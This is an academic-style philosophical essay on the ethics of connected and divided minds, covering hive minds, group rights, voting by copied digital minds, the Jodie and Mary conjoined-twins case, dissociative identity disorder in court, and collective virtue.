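In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that a person is an agent with a rational point of view of its own. On her view, a commitment to projects that need a unified point of view is what unifies a person, and having a single body is neither necessary nor sufficient. One human being could therefore contain several persons, and several human beings could together be one person. Like Korsgaard, Rovane emphasizes agency, but she doesn't tie it to one body and one life.

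This doesn't settle which kind of unity to aim for. Suppose ten people have formed a hive mind, and nine of them want to switch off the tenth, who keeps raising doubts about their plans. If the hive is the only person present, it is suppressing a nagging thought, but if the tenth still has a point of view, the nine are getting rid of a critic. They can't prove that the hive is the only person just by saying "we", since they would say "we" in either case.

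Sebo's rule gives the hive some power over its members. If the tenth member keeps seizing shared limbs, the others may restrain it, as a person may restrain an addictive personality that is wrecking life for the rest, but they may not silence it for disagreeing. If parties to justice must have roughly similar powers, however, the rule does not protect a member that is much weaker than the others. Sebo claims only that being in the circumstances of justice is *enough* to make two minds separate units, so he can allow that a weaker mind has claims on some other ground, such as its ability to suffer. He would then need another argument to show what those claims are.

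The whole may also have interests of its own. In Zohny and Savulescu's antidepressant case, the merged mind would have to live with the depression for most of the week if untreated, while the original person who refuses the drug would have to live with its effects during the few hours of separation. Because they share a body and some states, any decision about the drug affects both. If the effects could wear off before each separation, the merged mind could have its treatment. Otherwise, the time each would spend with the depression or the drug seems relevant, but the objector shouldn't lose automatically just because they exist for only a few hours a week.

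### Should people merge at all?

In the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2021, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked whether people should use technology to merge their minds. A couple might want to because so much unhappiness in love comes from not knowing what the other person thinks. But much of what people value in love requires another person. A gift or a kept promise would mean little between two people who had become one agent. A merger that left two points of view could preserve these things, but it would also preserve the possibility of quarrels and the duties that go with them.

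Danaher and Steve Petersen, also writing in 2021, defend hivemind societies in the journal *Neuroethics*. They think most people are wrong to be horrified by the idea. They also think such societies are plausible enough for people to ask seriously whether they would be good, and that they might allow sentient beings to flourish. They are right that unfamiliarity is a poor argument, since people raised in a hive might be equally horrified by the loneliness of separate minds.

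A more serious objection is that a hivemind society could lose the benefits that Sebo finds in conflict. If everyone shares the same values and those values are wrong, nobody will notice. Defenders of the hivemind can reply that it could keep dissenting members and learn from them faster than separate people can. That society would be much more attractive, but its members would still have something like rights against the whole, including a right to object.

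The fact that a hive might flourish does not give anyone permission to create one out of people who would rather stay as they are. People who joined early would need a way to separate again, and those who refused would need protection from a hive with, say, a thousand brains. Children born into the hive would be in the hardest position, because they might never develop the separate point of view they would need to ask whether they wanted to leave.

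## What rights do connected minds have against others, and who answers for their wrongs?

The neighbours, doctors and creditors of a hive of a thousand brains would need to know whether they were dealing with one party or a thousand, both when the hive claimed something from them and when it harmed them. Much smaller links raise the same difficulty. If Anna and Ben are linked so that both feel the blow when a stranger hits Anna's hand with a hammer, it isn't obvious whether the stranger has wronged one person or two.

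### "Their" right or "its" right

A group right belongs to a group as a whole, not to its members individually. A student's right to use the university library is not a group right, even though only members of the university have it. Peter Jones's *Group Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two conceptions of such rights. On the *corporate* conception, the group holds the right and has moral standing of its own. On the *collective* conception, only the members have moral standing, but they jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone.

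Jones illustrates the collective conception with a city full of dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too weak to oblige the city to build them, but all the pedestrians' interests together may be strong enough. The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks people have a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. For Raz, a right is collective if it serves people's interests, as members of a group, in some public good, and no single member's interest would justify the duty.

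Connected minds could have collective, corporate and individual rights. Suppose a radio mast interferes with a link that a thousand people use, and gives each of them a faint itch. One itch wouldn't oblige the owner to move the mast, but a thousand might, and the linked people would then have a collective right to have it moved. If they formed a hive mind with plans of its own, the hive might also have a corporate right to own a building, which would survive changes in membership. Each member would still have an individual right not to be assaulted.

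The link between their minds doesn't make the right about the mast collective. As *Group rights and shared interests* points out, accounts like Raz's treat stamp collectors and nations alike, as collections of individuals with a common interest. The pedestrians have a collective right even though their minds aren't linked, and Anna and Ben have none, though they share a sensation.

### One pain and two complaints

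By Raz's test, Anna and Ben have separate rights against the stranger with the hammer, rather than one right that they own together. Ben's interest in avoiding the pain would be reason enough for a duty even if Anna felt nothing. A state-counter, who counts their shared pain only once, can therefore still say that the stranger wronged both of them.

The *choice* theory, the main rival to Raz's, leads to the same answer. It holds that to have a right is to control whether somebody else must perform a duty. Anna can release a boxing opponent from the duty not to hit her, but not from a duty to Ben, so an opponent who knows about the link would need Ben's consent too. As with Anna's carpentry, the strength of Ben's claim would depend on what each of them stood to lose.

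The counting rule also matters for collective rights, which depend on adding interests together. If the mast gives each of the thousand people a separate itch, there are a thousand itches. If the link makes them share one itch, a subject-counter still finds a thousand interests, but a state-counter finds one faint itch, too little to oblige the owner to do anything. To protect the linked people, the state-counter would have to identify a separate harm to each of them, such as a lost hour of concentration. Sharing a state can therefore weaken a collective right without changing individual rights.

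### Medicine, property and contracts

Suppose a hospital draws lots for a single dose of a life-saving drug. If Anna and Ben both need it, each should have a ticket, because each has a life to lose. If the dose would save a pair of conjoined twins who share a liver, the twins have a stronger case than a stranger who needs it, because both twins will die without it.

Selves within one body are harder to count. Sebo thinks a day self and a night self owe each other fair treatment. Two selves can have such claims against each other and still count once when a hospital allocates a drug by lottery, perhaps because they would lose the same life. Giving their body two tickets would reward people for being divided, and Sebo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that many people have a work self, a family self and a friend self. It is harder to justify a single ticket for the poet and the punk, whom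 an evil scientist put into one body. They had two lives before he interfered, and a single ticket would penalise them for what he did.

Property raises few problems while minds stay apart, but splitting and copying would create many. When Clara divides into Lefty and Righty, both have an equal claim to her house, and the obvious solution is for them to own it together. Her debts are also manageable, because many legal systems already let a lender recover a whole debt from either of two borrowers, who then settle up between themselves. The lender is repaid only once. A promise to sing at a friend's wedding is different, because the friend presumably wants one singer and may care which.

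Copying would make such cases common among digital minds. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether an original would own its copy. Sebo argues that a copy matters as much as the original, just as a twin matters as much as an only child. If he is right, the original can't own the copy, any more than one twin can own the other. That doesn't mean the copy owns half of the original's savings. Equal shares seem fair if nobody can tell which mind came first, but the law would then have to stop anyone from halving a mind's wealth by copying it without its consent.

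People who make contracts with connected minds need to know who has agreed to what. If Doug the punk signs a lease at midnight, a landlord who knows about the poet has no reason to think the poet has agreed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests handling such problems by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble. The bundle must have an "address", meaning a stable party that others can identify and hold to account. The paper's model is the old practice of suing a ship. When the owner is far away or hiding behind shell companies, a court can arrest the vessel and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe the ship is conscious.

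A hive could register as a single contracting party in this way, with a fund for its creditors, while its members kept their individual rights. This works well for contracts, which depend on convention, but community recognition is a poor basis for the right not to be hurt. Leibo and colleagues think a being becomes a person only when a community recognises it as one, so a community could deny protection to a suffering member of the hive because recognition would be burdensome. Sebo's approach is safer on this point. He uses "legal person" for any being that can have at least one legal right or duty, and would apply the term to every AI system that might be sentient.

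### Votes

Voting is harder than contracting because every extra voter makes everyone else's vote count for less. Suppose 400 people favour a new road and 600 oppose it. If one of the 400 can make 201 copies of herself the night before the vote, the road wins by 601 to 600. Sebo admits that he has no answer to this problem. He worries about letting copies swing the vote, but also about denying them a vote, because they did nothing wrong by coming into existence and the result will affect their interests.

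A waiting period would stop last-minute copying, but not copying done far enough in advance. Human parents also create voters, but it takes them about eighteen years, and the children often disagree with them. Dividing the original's vote among the copies would remove the incentive to copy, but it would leave each copy with a tiny fraction of a vote for life, even after the copies come to disagree. It seems better to limit copying and give full votes to whoever exists, although that requires control over computers that perhaps no state has.

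When linked minds vote, Sebo thinks much depends on what the votes are for. It doesn't matter that many voters reason identically if an election is meant to count preferences, but it does if the election is meant to find the truth by collecting different perspectives. Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a factual question. When they judge independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a link makes two of them always agree, those two always form the majority, so the majority is right only 60% of the time and the third vote never changes the result.

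This is a reason to want linked voters to think separately, but a weak reason to take away anyone's vote. Married couples and loyal readers of one newspaper also tend to agree, and nobody proposes making them share a vote. The loss of ballot secrecy is a more serious problem, because if Ben remembers everything Anna does, he knows how she voted and can punish her for it.

Connected minds could also have equal standing with other people but live under somewhat different rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that even an AI system without feelings could be a person if it had two capacities that Rawls thought sufficient for citizenship, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. But they doubt that such persons should have exactly the same rights as human beings, partly because their identity and conditions for continuing to exist would be so different.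 Their test suggests that a hive member with its own conception of the good should have its own vote, but the hive as a whole needn't have another. Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests decision-makers must consider, from participants, who help to decide. A hive could be a stakeholder, as a company or a small child is now.

### Jodie and Mary

In September 2000, the English Court of Appeal had to decide what outsiders owe to two people in a joined body. *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) concerned six-week-old twins joined at the lower abdomen, whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs hardly worked, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, perhaps a little longer. Surgery to separate them would very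 probably give Jodie a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes of surgeons cutting the artery. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent, and the hospital asked the courts to declare the operation lawful.

The judges considered whether Mary was a separate person, because some commentators had questioned it. Doctors pointed out that the twins had two heads and two brains, were alert at different times, and fed differently. Lord Justice Ward found this conclusive. He thought Mary was a person in both civil and criminal law, despite her complete dependence on her sister.

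The trial judge had allowed the operation, reasoning that it merely withdrew Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may stop feeding a patient who will never regain consciousness. The appeal judges rejected that comparison, since surgery is something doctors do to a patient, but they allowed the operation too. Ward and Lord Justice Brooke held that an operation that would kill Mary couldn't be in her interests, so they had to balance the doctors' duty to her against their duty to Jodie. They considered what the operation would do for each girl in her actual condition, and refused to ask which girl's life was worth more. Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the operation was in both girls' interests, because it would give Mary a body of her own and staying alive brought her no benefit.

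The judges also disagreed about why the surgeons wouldn't be committing murder. Brooke recalls in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (2015) that English law had long refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder. The leading case, from 1884, concerned shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate the ship's boy. Ward relied on something close to self-defence and compared Mary to a six-year-old who innocently turns a machine gun on his classmates. Walker held that her death would be a foreseen result of the operation, not its purpose. Brooke accepted necessity. The judges in 1884 had asked who could decide whose life should be given up, and he thought Mary's condition had already determined whose it would be. Surgeons separated the twins that November, and Mary died.

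Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that surgeons could rely on the precedent today, and thinks they might have to persuade a jury that they had a defence. He adds that if conjoined twins turned out to value being joined, courts might postpone separation until the children could choose for themselves.

The case is good evidence that two people can depend on the same organs, one of them entirely, and still have separate claims on their doctors. But it concerned joined bodies, not joined minds. The court was convinced by evidence that the two had separate brains that woke and slept separately. Such evidence might be less clear for the Hogan twins, though a court would surely count them as two people too, since they have two heads and can disagree, for example about ketchup. The same evidence wouldn't help with Zohny and Savulescu's "singular duo", the couple who have two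 brains but speak with one mind.

### The night self who cheats

Sebo introduces the problem of wrongdoing with another quarrel between a day self and a night self. The day self asks the night self to take it easy. The night self goes out drinking anyway and cheats on their partner, and the day self wakes up horrified. Sebo's answer to whether the day self is responsible is "yes and no", because a person can be responsible in stronger and weaker ways:

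- *Direct blame* is for whoever knowingly and willingly did the wrong. To the extent that the two selves are separate subjects, only the night self deserves it.
- *Indirect responsibility* is for those who helped to bring the wrong about. The day self has some if it acted in ways that foreseeably led to the cheating, for example by accepting an invitation to the kind of party where this always happens.
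- *Criticism for shared dispositions* is appropriate if the cheating revealed a trait that both selves have, such as carelessness about the partner's feelings.
- *Answerability* comes from representing the whole. A new president may have to apologise for what a predecessor did, although everybody knows that the new president didn't do it. The day self may owe the partner an apology for the same reason, and would be to blame for refusing to give one.

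In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sebo compares the last of these to the position of a parent whose child throws a baseball through a neighbour's window. The parent should pay for the window, but the neighbour shouldn't berate them. He also considers a conjoined twin who hits a sibling. The other twin isn't to blame for the blow, but might be negligent if she saw it coming and could have stopped it.

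These grades of responsibility depend on different connections. Indirect responsibility requires some foresight and influence, and criticism for a trait requires an overlap of character, but answerability requires neither. A day self that had nothing in common with the night self might still be the only one who could answer to the partner in the morning. But if Anna steals a watch with her left hand, Ben isn't responsible in any of these ways just because he can feel the strap.

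The comparison with a president is imperfect because presidents, unlike the day self, seek their office and can resign from it. A promise may explain the day self's position better. If the day self promised to be faithful, knowing that the night self would also have to keep the promise, it gave something like a guarantee and may owe the partner more than an apology. If the night self appeared only years later, perhaps after a head injury, the promise explains less, and the day self is more like a president who has inherited a scandal.

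### Alters in court

Criminal courts have faced a similar problem with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, in which one human being appears to have several personalities. Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, describes the defence that the dominant personality couldn't appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of what another personality, or alter, was doing. This defence has succeeded in some American cases and failed in others.

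Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke explain in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* that the usual legal tests don't fit people with multiple personalities. Courts ask whether an individual could understand the consequences of an action, or could keep to the law. An alter who forges a cheque may understand what it is doing, while the personality who later stands trial remembers nothing about it. The answer then depends on which of them the court means by "the individual".

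Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, argued in the 1990s that courts should usually acquit defendants with dissociative identity disorder, unless all the alters knew about the crime and went along with it. Her main concern was that a conviction punishes innocent alters along with the guilty one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would instead presume that people with the disorder are responsible unless they were insane at the time of the act, which typically means they were delusional.

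Saks takes the innocent alter's complaint seriously, but her rule would be dangerous if courts extended it to connected minds in general. A hive could make itself immune from punishment by keeping one member asleep during every robbery. The rival presumption closes that loophole, but it assumes that the human being is the right unit to hold responsible, which is what the innocent alter disputes. Claims about alters are also hard to verify, since a defendant facing prison has an obvious motive to blame one. *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000) notes that the disorder also raises doubts about how suggestible patients are and how reliably defendants report their own states of mind.

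Maiese (2017), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility*, takes a position between acquittal and full blame. On her view, the disorder weakens a person's ability to act autonomously but leaves the underlying capacity intact, so the person is "weakly responsible". This seems right for one person with a divided mind, but not for two people in one body. If Doug burgles a house while the poet is unconscious, the poet is not responsible for the burglary.

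It may help to ask about control and rationality before identity. Nobody blames a man for a murder he commits in a dream, although he is the same person when he wakes up, so being the same person as the wrongdoer is not enough for blame. A court could determine whether there was a guilty mind by asking whether whoever was in control understood the act and could have refrained from it, but it would still have to decide what to do with the other connected minds.

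### When the whole is the wrongdoer

When connected minds do wrong, the guilty party may sometimes be the group as a whole. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose view Jones summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think a group is an agent if it can form its own beliefs and desires and act on them with minimal consistency. Companies, churches and states can do this. To be a person, a group must also be able to take on obligations to others and honour them, which is why a robot could be an agent without being a person. List and Pettit conclude that such groups are morally responsible for what they do but should have fewer rights than human beings.

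The philosopher Peter French adds that sometimes part of a company's responsibility can't be assigned to any of its staff. Suppose a hive of ten defrauds a bank. Each member knows only a tenth of the plan, which looks harmless by itself, and only the combined mind knows the whole plan. No member deserves direct blame, so unless the hive itself is a wrongdoer, nobody is at fault for the bank's loss. But blaming the hive doesn't make any particular member guilty, just as an oil company's guilt doesn't make its receptionist guilty.

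French contrasts organised groups with mere aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop, who can be responsible only as individuals. Anna and Ben are an aggregate, because their link gives them no way to decide anything together. A day self and a night self could be either an organised group or an aggregate. If they can make commitments that hold day and night, they have something like a nation's institutions, and they form a whole that the day self can represent. If they can't, the comparison with a president is much weaker. The partner therefore has the weakest claim to an apology when the selves are most divided, which is awkward because that is when they may do the most damage.

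If a hive has experiences of its own, dissolving it might be closer to an execution than to winding up a company. A court can wind up a fraudulent company without hurting anyone except the people involved with it, but dissolving the hive could hurt the hive itself.

### Punishing one and sparing the other

Suppose one conjoined twin commits murder while her sister begs her to stop. If the court sends the murderer to prison, it knowingly imprisons her innocent sister too. Every prison system sometimes jails innocent people, but it does so by mistake. Prisoners' children also suffer, but they aren't imprisoned themselves.

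Acquittal fully protects the innocent sister, but the murderer could then kill again without fear of punishment, and people might even hire her to do it. Acquittal is also inaccurate, since she undoubtedly committed the murder. A court could instead convict the guilty twin and decline to imprison her. The conviction would publicly condemn the crime and separate the question of guilt from the question of what the state may do about it.

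A shorter sentence is hard to defend as a compromise when one twin is wholly innocent. If her sister deserves ten years, a five-year sentence punishes the sister too little and still imprisons the innocent twin for five years. A shorter sentence makes more sense if the second twin was partly at fault, for example if she knew about the plan and kept quiet. It might then be roughly what she deserved, although her sister would still receive less than she deserved.

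Penalties other than prison can more easily be limited to the guilty twin. A court could fine her if she has money of her own, order her to compensate the victim's family, or bar her from certain kinds of work. With some connections, a court could even confine only the guilty mind. Doug controls the shared body only from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., so he could serve his sentence at night and leave the poet free during the day, as long as the poet didn't inherit his memories of the cell. If two minds have separate bodies and a link that carries memories, the court could imprison one and switch off the link for the length of the sentence. That would spare the other mind the memories of prison, but would itself seriously harm that mind if it relied on the link.

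For AI systems, Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court might seize a guilty system's funds or "arrest" its core software. Seizing funds would work for connected systems that kept separate accounts. But if an innocent mind ran on the same code and couldn't run anywhere else, arresting the software would be like jailing the conjoined twins.

Splitting causes the opposite problem, with too many guilty parties. If Clara robs a bank and then divides into Lefty and Righty, both remember the robbery and have her character. Ten years in prison for each would add up to twenty years for one crime, but five years each would let any robber halve her punishment by dividing. Each successor is as closely connected to the robber as Clara would have been if she had not divided, so each seems to deserve the full sentence, though the bank should get its money back only once.

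None of these remedies helps much if the guilty conjoined twin is certain to kill again. Sebo accepts that protecting the community may require measures that affect both twins. The closest comparison is quarantine, in which the state confines people who have done nothing wrong because they are dangerous to others. Judges could instead borrow Walker's reasoning about Jodie and Mary, and say that confining the innocent sister is a foreseen result and not the purpose, but that case is less similar because the surgeons had no other way to save Jodie, while a court can usually punish a murderer in some other way. If the twins are confined as in quarantine, they should live somewhere comfortable, with regular reviews of whether they are still dangerous, and the state should pay the innocent sister for the years she loses.

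## Do connected minds share virtues and vices?

A court that convicts one conjoined twin judges a single act, but the people who live with the twins also want to know each one's character, such as whether she is honest or short-tempered. Virtues and vices are stable dispositions to act, feel and judge in certain ways. A generous woman, for example, notices when somebody needs what she has, cares about the need and gives for that person's sake. In *Collective Virtue*, Byerly and Byerly call such dispositions "multi-track" because they show in several kinds of behaviour, and add that people have them to different degrees.

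Two connected minds could have one virtue between them in two ways. They might share a single disposition, as Anna and Ben share the throbbing. Or they might together form something larger, such as a person or a hive, that has its own disposition.

### One temper or two?

Suppose a single circuit, in a region that Anna's and Ben's brains share, makes both of them quick to anger. Calming the circuit would calm them both. By contrast, two brothers with an irritable father may both grow up quick to anger, but if one learns to control his temper, the other's doesn't change. Whether two people share a trait in Anna and Ben's way is easier to test than whether they share a pain. Doctors could treat Anna for a year and see whether Ben becomes calmer too, provided that he doesn't know about the treatment and isn't just responding to Anna being calmer.

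But a circuit that produces anger is not by itself a vice. Anna's character also depends on whether she thinks she is entitled to shout, whether she stops when she sees that she is frightening someone, and whether she is sorry afterwards. If she and Ben differ in these ways, she may be patient through constant effort while he is a bully, even though they share the circuit. Roelofs and Sebo's holism about valence was controversial because a burn seems bad in itself. Holism about character is much easier to accept, since hardly anyone would call a single impulse a virtue. Connected minds could therefore share many ingredients of honesty or patience and still have separate characters. To share a virtue, they would also have to share its motives and judgements.

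### The self as a centre of gravity

Whether a part of a person, a whole person and a group can each have a character depends on what having a character requires. Sebo's answer builds on an analogy from Daniel Dennett's *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992).

Dennett calls a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction. A chair's centre of gravity, for example, is the point on which its weight balances. The point has a location but no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that the two were the same thing. Yet centres of gravity help to explain things. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, "because its centre of gravity is so low" can be as good an answer as "because it's nailed to the table".

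Dennett thinks a self is a theorist's fiction too. People are harder to predict than chairs, and we predict them by organising what they say and do around a central character, much as readers of *Moby-Dick* piece together who Ishmael is. To answer the objection that it took a real self, Melville, to invent Ishmael, Dennett imagines an unconscious machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the machine wheels and a camera. When somebody hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with a bat in the story, and when somebody shuts it in a cupboard, it calls for help. The story now follows what happens to a real object, though no self wrote it. Dennett believes that human brains also produce a running autobiography, and that the self is its main character.

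This account allows one body to have more than one self. If a forgetful novelist wrote a sequel that contradicted the first book, readers might make sense of the two books by treating the hero as two characters. Similarly, if someone's behaviour makes much better sense as the work of two characters than of one, Dennett would say that there are two selves, without needing to find anything extra in the brain.

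Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, objects that people's stories about themselves are often wrong. In an example he takes from the philosopher Marya Schechtman, a man forgets how often he was mean to his siblings and sincerely believes he is a loving brother. If his self were the main character in his own story, it would be loving, and it couldn't explain why he punches his brother. Similarly, people can't move their centre of gravity by believing that their head weighs 100 pounds. So Sebo identifies the self with the character that people are *trying* to describe, which is a simple, coherent set of dispositions at the centre of their real, constantly shifting ones, like an average or a compromise. He calls it a centre of psychological gravity, and its traits don't depend directly on what anyone believes about them.

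In his 2022 talk, Sebo applies the centre-of-gravity analogy to connected minds. An arm, a person and a human pyramid can each have a centre of gravity at the same time, and which one matters depends on what might fall. Likewise, a night self, a whole person and a group can each have a character, because explaining and predicting behaviour at each level is sometimes useful.

However, averages can hide what matters most about a character. Sebo gives the example of someone who keeps about half their promises, tending to keep them with people who keep theirs and break them with people who don't. He describes the self at the centre as "somewhat trustworthy". Saying that this person treats others as others treat them would be just as simple and much more informative. Sebo accepts that a centre of psychological gravity will sometimes mislead, and by "compromise" he may mean something more flexible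 than an average. His theory is more plausible if the self is whatever simple description works best, whether or not that is an average.

### How honest is the whole person?

In the talk, Sebo imagines a day self who is 80% honest and a night self who is 70% honest. A friend who only ever meets one of them needs to know only about that one. A partner has to decide whether to build a life with the whole person, and Sebo suggests that the partner should take "some kind of average" of the two selves' dispositions, or combine them in some other way.

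The choice of method matters. Suppose that "80% honest" means telling the truth on 80% of the occasions when a lie would be convenient, and that such occasions come up equally often in every waking hour. The day self is awake for twelve hours and the night self for four. The partner sees the day self for an hour at breakfast and the night self for three hours in the evening.

| Who wants to know | Method | Expected honesty |
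|---|---|---|
| A colleague who meets only the day self | Day self alone | 80% |
| A drinking companion who meets only the night self | Night self alone | 70% |
| A flatmate who spends equal time with each | Plain average | 75% |
| Someone describing the person's waking life as a whole | Average weighted by waking hours | 77.5% |
| The partner, about ordinary conversation | Average weighted by hours together | 72.5% |
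| The partner, about something that one lie would ruin | Weakest link | 70% at most |

An average suits dealings in which later truths can make up for an earlier lie, but not those in which one lie does lasting damage. Suppose the partner asks both selves whether the rent has gone out, and a lie from either would end the relationship. If the selves lie independently, the chance that both tell the truth is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. It rises to 70% if the day self lies only when the night self does too, and falls to 50% if they never lie about the same thing. So the weakest-link rule, though it sounds pessimistic, gives the highest possible chance that both tell the truth. If the partner needs the truth from only one of them, the chance is 94% when they lie independently, though the partner still has to work out which to believe when their answers conflict.

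Sebo compares the partner to a government considering a treaty with a country where two parties take turns in power. A government that trusts only one of the parties should be wary of signing, because the other will be in power for part of the time the treaty is in force. A merchant who sells grain to the same country one shipload at a time has less to fear from a change of government, and could reasonably judge the country by the two parties' average trustworthiness.

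The partner can also do better than relying on an average by telling the two selves apart and asking important questions in the morning. Averages are most useful to people who can't tell which self they are dealing with or can't choose when to deal with it. An average also doesn't describe either self fairly. If the partner leaves because of the night self's lies, the day self loses the relationship too, but a colleague who called the day self 72.5% honest would underrate its honesty.

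### When the whole differs from its parts

All these calculations start from the honesty of the two selves. Philosophers who study groups call the equivalent view of group character *summative*. On a simple version, a jury is fair-minded if and only if all or most of its members are. Reza Lahroodi, in *Collective Epistemic Virtues*, argues that accounts which reduce a group's virtues to those of its members are either too weak or too strong. In one of his examples, the members of a church committee are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because each wants to seem to follow the church's line.

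Miranda Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, thinks a summativist can explain the committee's closed-mindedness, since it may just be the sum of how the members behave at meetings, even if they behave out of character there. She prefers the example of a committee that runs an amateur dramatics society. Its members are wholeheartedly committed to the society's future in their role on the committee, though as local residents they wouldn't be sorry to see it fold, because it takes up all the parking spaces on Thursday evenings. They have this commitment only in their role, so we can't find it by adding up what they are like apart from the group.

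On Fricker's own, non-summative account, a group has a virtue when its members jointly commit to the virtue's aim and then reliably achieve it. Members can hold each other to a joint commitment. For example, if a research team agrees to repeat an experiment and one scientist works on something else instead, the others can demand an explanation.

Byerly and Byerly replace the commitment with a disposition. For them, a group has a virtue to the extent that its members are disposed, as members, to behave as the virtue requires. People can commit to being careful and still show no inclination to act carefully. Dispositions also come in degrees, as virtues seem to, whereas people either have made a commitment or haven't. This version fits connected minds better, because on Fricker's account a day self and a night self who had never agreed on anything couldn't have a joint virtue, however well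 their habits fit together.

Groups can also have vices that none of their members has. Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, borrow a case from the philosopher Kendy Hess about a company whose employees all care about the environment. One of them picks a plan for a new production line, and others adjust it to cut costs, improve safety or use chemicals that are easier to buy. Each change is reasonable, but the finished line pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay call the company careless because nothing in its decision-making would catch such a problem. In their reverse case, the employees don't care about the environment, but the company does little harm because they carefully follow its policy of checking for damage.

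The same could happen to two selves who never lie. Suppose the day self tells the partner that they will be home for dinner on Friday, and means it. The night self, who doesn't remember the conversation, has already promised Friday to a friend. This happens most weeks. Any average of the two selves' honesty is 100%, but nobody can rely on what this person says. The fault is a kind of carelessness in how the selves coordinate. A shared diary might fix it without making either self more truthful.

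Using the diary might even count as a kind of virtue that undivided people can't have. Byerly and Byerly describe two virtues that they think only groups can have. Self-regulation is a group's disposition to hold its members to its standards, and solidarity is the members' disposition to care for and stand by each other. They argue that individuals lack these virtues because individuals have no members. But a person who consists of a day self and a night self does have something like members, and so does a hive. *Do Collective Epistemic Virtues have to be Scaled-Up Individual Virtues?* (2021) questions whether group virtues need to resemble individual ones at all. There is good reason to think that some virtues of connected minds wouldn't. A hive that reliably listened to its one dissenting member would have an admirable trait, and the closest thing to it in a separate person is probably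 a willingness to take one's own doubts seriously.

### Is character only a way of predicting people?

Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replies to a critic that a theorist's fiction is an abstraction, not an illusion. The equator and the dollar are abstractions, but sailors do cross the equator and people do run out of dollars. Sebo is willing to call selves either real or fictional, as long as we call centres of gravity the same. This is a good answer to the worry that, if selves are useful fictions, a description of character has nothing to be true of, and calling a self honest might only be a forecast. The night self's lies are real events, and "70% honest" summarises them accurately or inaccurately.

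Predictive value is a weaker answer to the worry about praise and blame, because many things are predictable without being virtuous. Gilbert the robot is an awkward example for Dennett and Sebo. The story it produces matches what happens to it very closely, so if prediction were the only test, Gilbert might be more honest than either the day self or the night self. Yet Dennett stipulates that Gilbert isn't conscious and doesn't think. Few people would admire its honesty, because it doesn't tell the truth out of concern for the truth or for its readers.

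Fricker makes a similar point about a jury of bigots whose prejudices happen to cancel out, so that it reaches a fair verdict by luck. She thinks the jury has at most a "shadow" of fair-mindedness, because a virtuous agent must act well *because of* a good motive or skill. Baddorf and McKay respond that the verdict needn't be luck. If the legal system reliably picks jurors with opposing biases, they would credit the fair verdict to a collective virtue, perhaps one that belongs to the legal system and not to the jury. This answers the objection about luck, but it doesn't obviously show that the collective has a good motive. If somebody designed the system to be fair, the motive seems to be the designer's, and if the system arose by chance and merely persists, it is hard to see whose motive it could be.

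Baddorf and McKay's broader theory is that groups have virtues by imitating those of individuals. A group needs a fairly broad and stable disposition that plays the same role as the individual virtue and is directed at the same things. A government's official stance on immigration, for example, can have the same content as a person's beliefs about it, even if the government has no mind. They discuss the philosopher Sean Cordell's dilemma that groups without minds can't have virtue if it requires the ability to reflect on what is worth doing, but if it doesn't, a group's supposed virtues may just be desirable features of its structure. Baddorf and McKay answer that agency comes in degrees. A knife's sharpness is a good quality that involves no agency, human courage involves a great deal, and a well-run charity is closer to the human end. They add that a member might reflect on the group's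 behalf.

Cordell's dilemma is less of a threat to connected minds than to companies, because connected minds already contain minds. The day self and the night self each have motives and can reflect on them. A hive that deliberated as a single mind could have motives of its own too. The difficult case is a person whose two selves never deliberate together. "72.5% honest" may then be an excellent forecast that the partner can rely on when deciding whether to stay, but it doesn't describe anyone's motives. The partner's gratitude for the truths and resentment of the lies should go to the self who told them. Baddorf and McKay would probably allow somewhat more, since they think people can sensibly admire or disdain an organisation as a whole.

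### Borrowed restraint

Suppose a richer link lets Anna's calm damp Ben's anger whenever it rises, and Ben hasn't raised his voice for five years. He behaves like a gentle man, but Byerly and Byerly's discussion of *masked* dispositions gives a reason to doubt that he is one. They imagine a magician who casts a protective spell on a fragile glass every time it falls. The glass never breaks, but it is still fragile. Ben may likewise be as irritable as ever, with Anna's calm masking his irritability. The obvious test is to switch off the link and see whether he gets angry when insulted.

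This test can't be enough by itself, because everyone's self-control depends on something they could lose. Many mild people would become aggressive after certain brain injuries, and nobody concludes that they were aggressive all along. It matters more whether the restraint is part of Ben's own mind. If Anna's brain merely sends a soothing signal, she is restraining him from outside. But if she and Ben share the states of noticing the anger, judging it excessive and holding back, the restraint is his as well as hers, and both deserve credit for it. Crediting both isn't objectionable double counting, since two people who write a good novel together can each be proud of the whole book.

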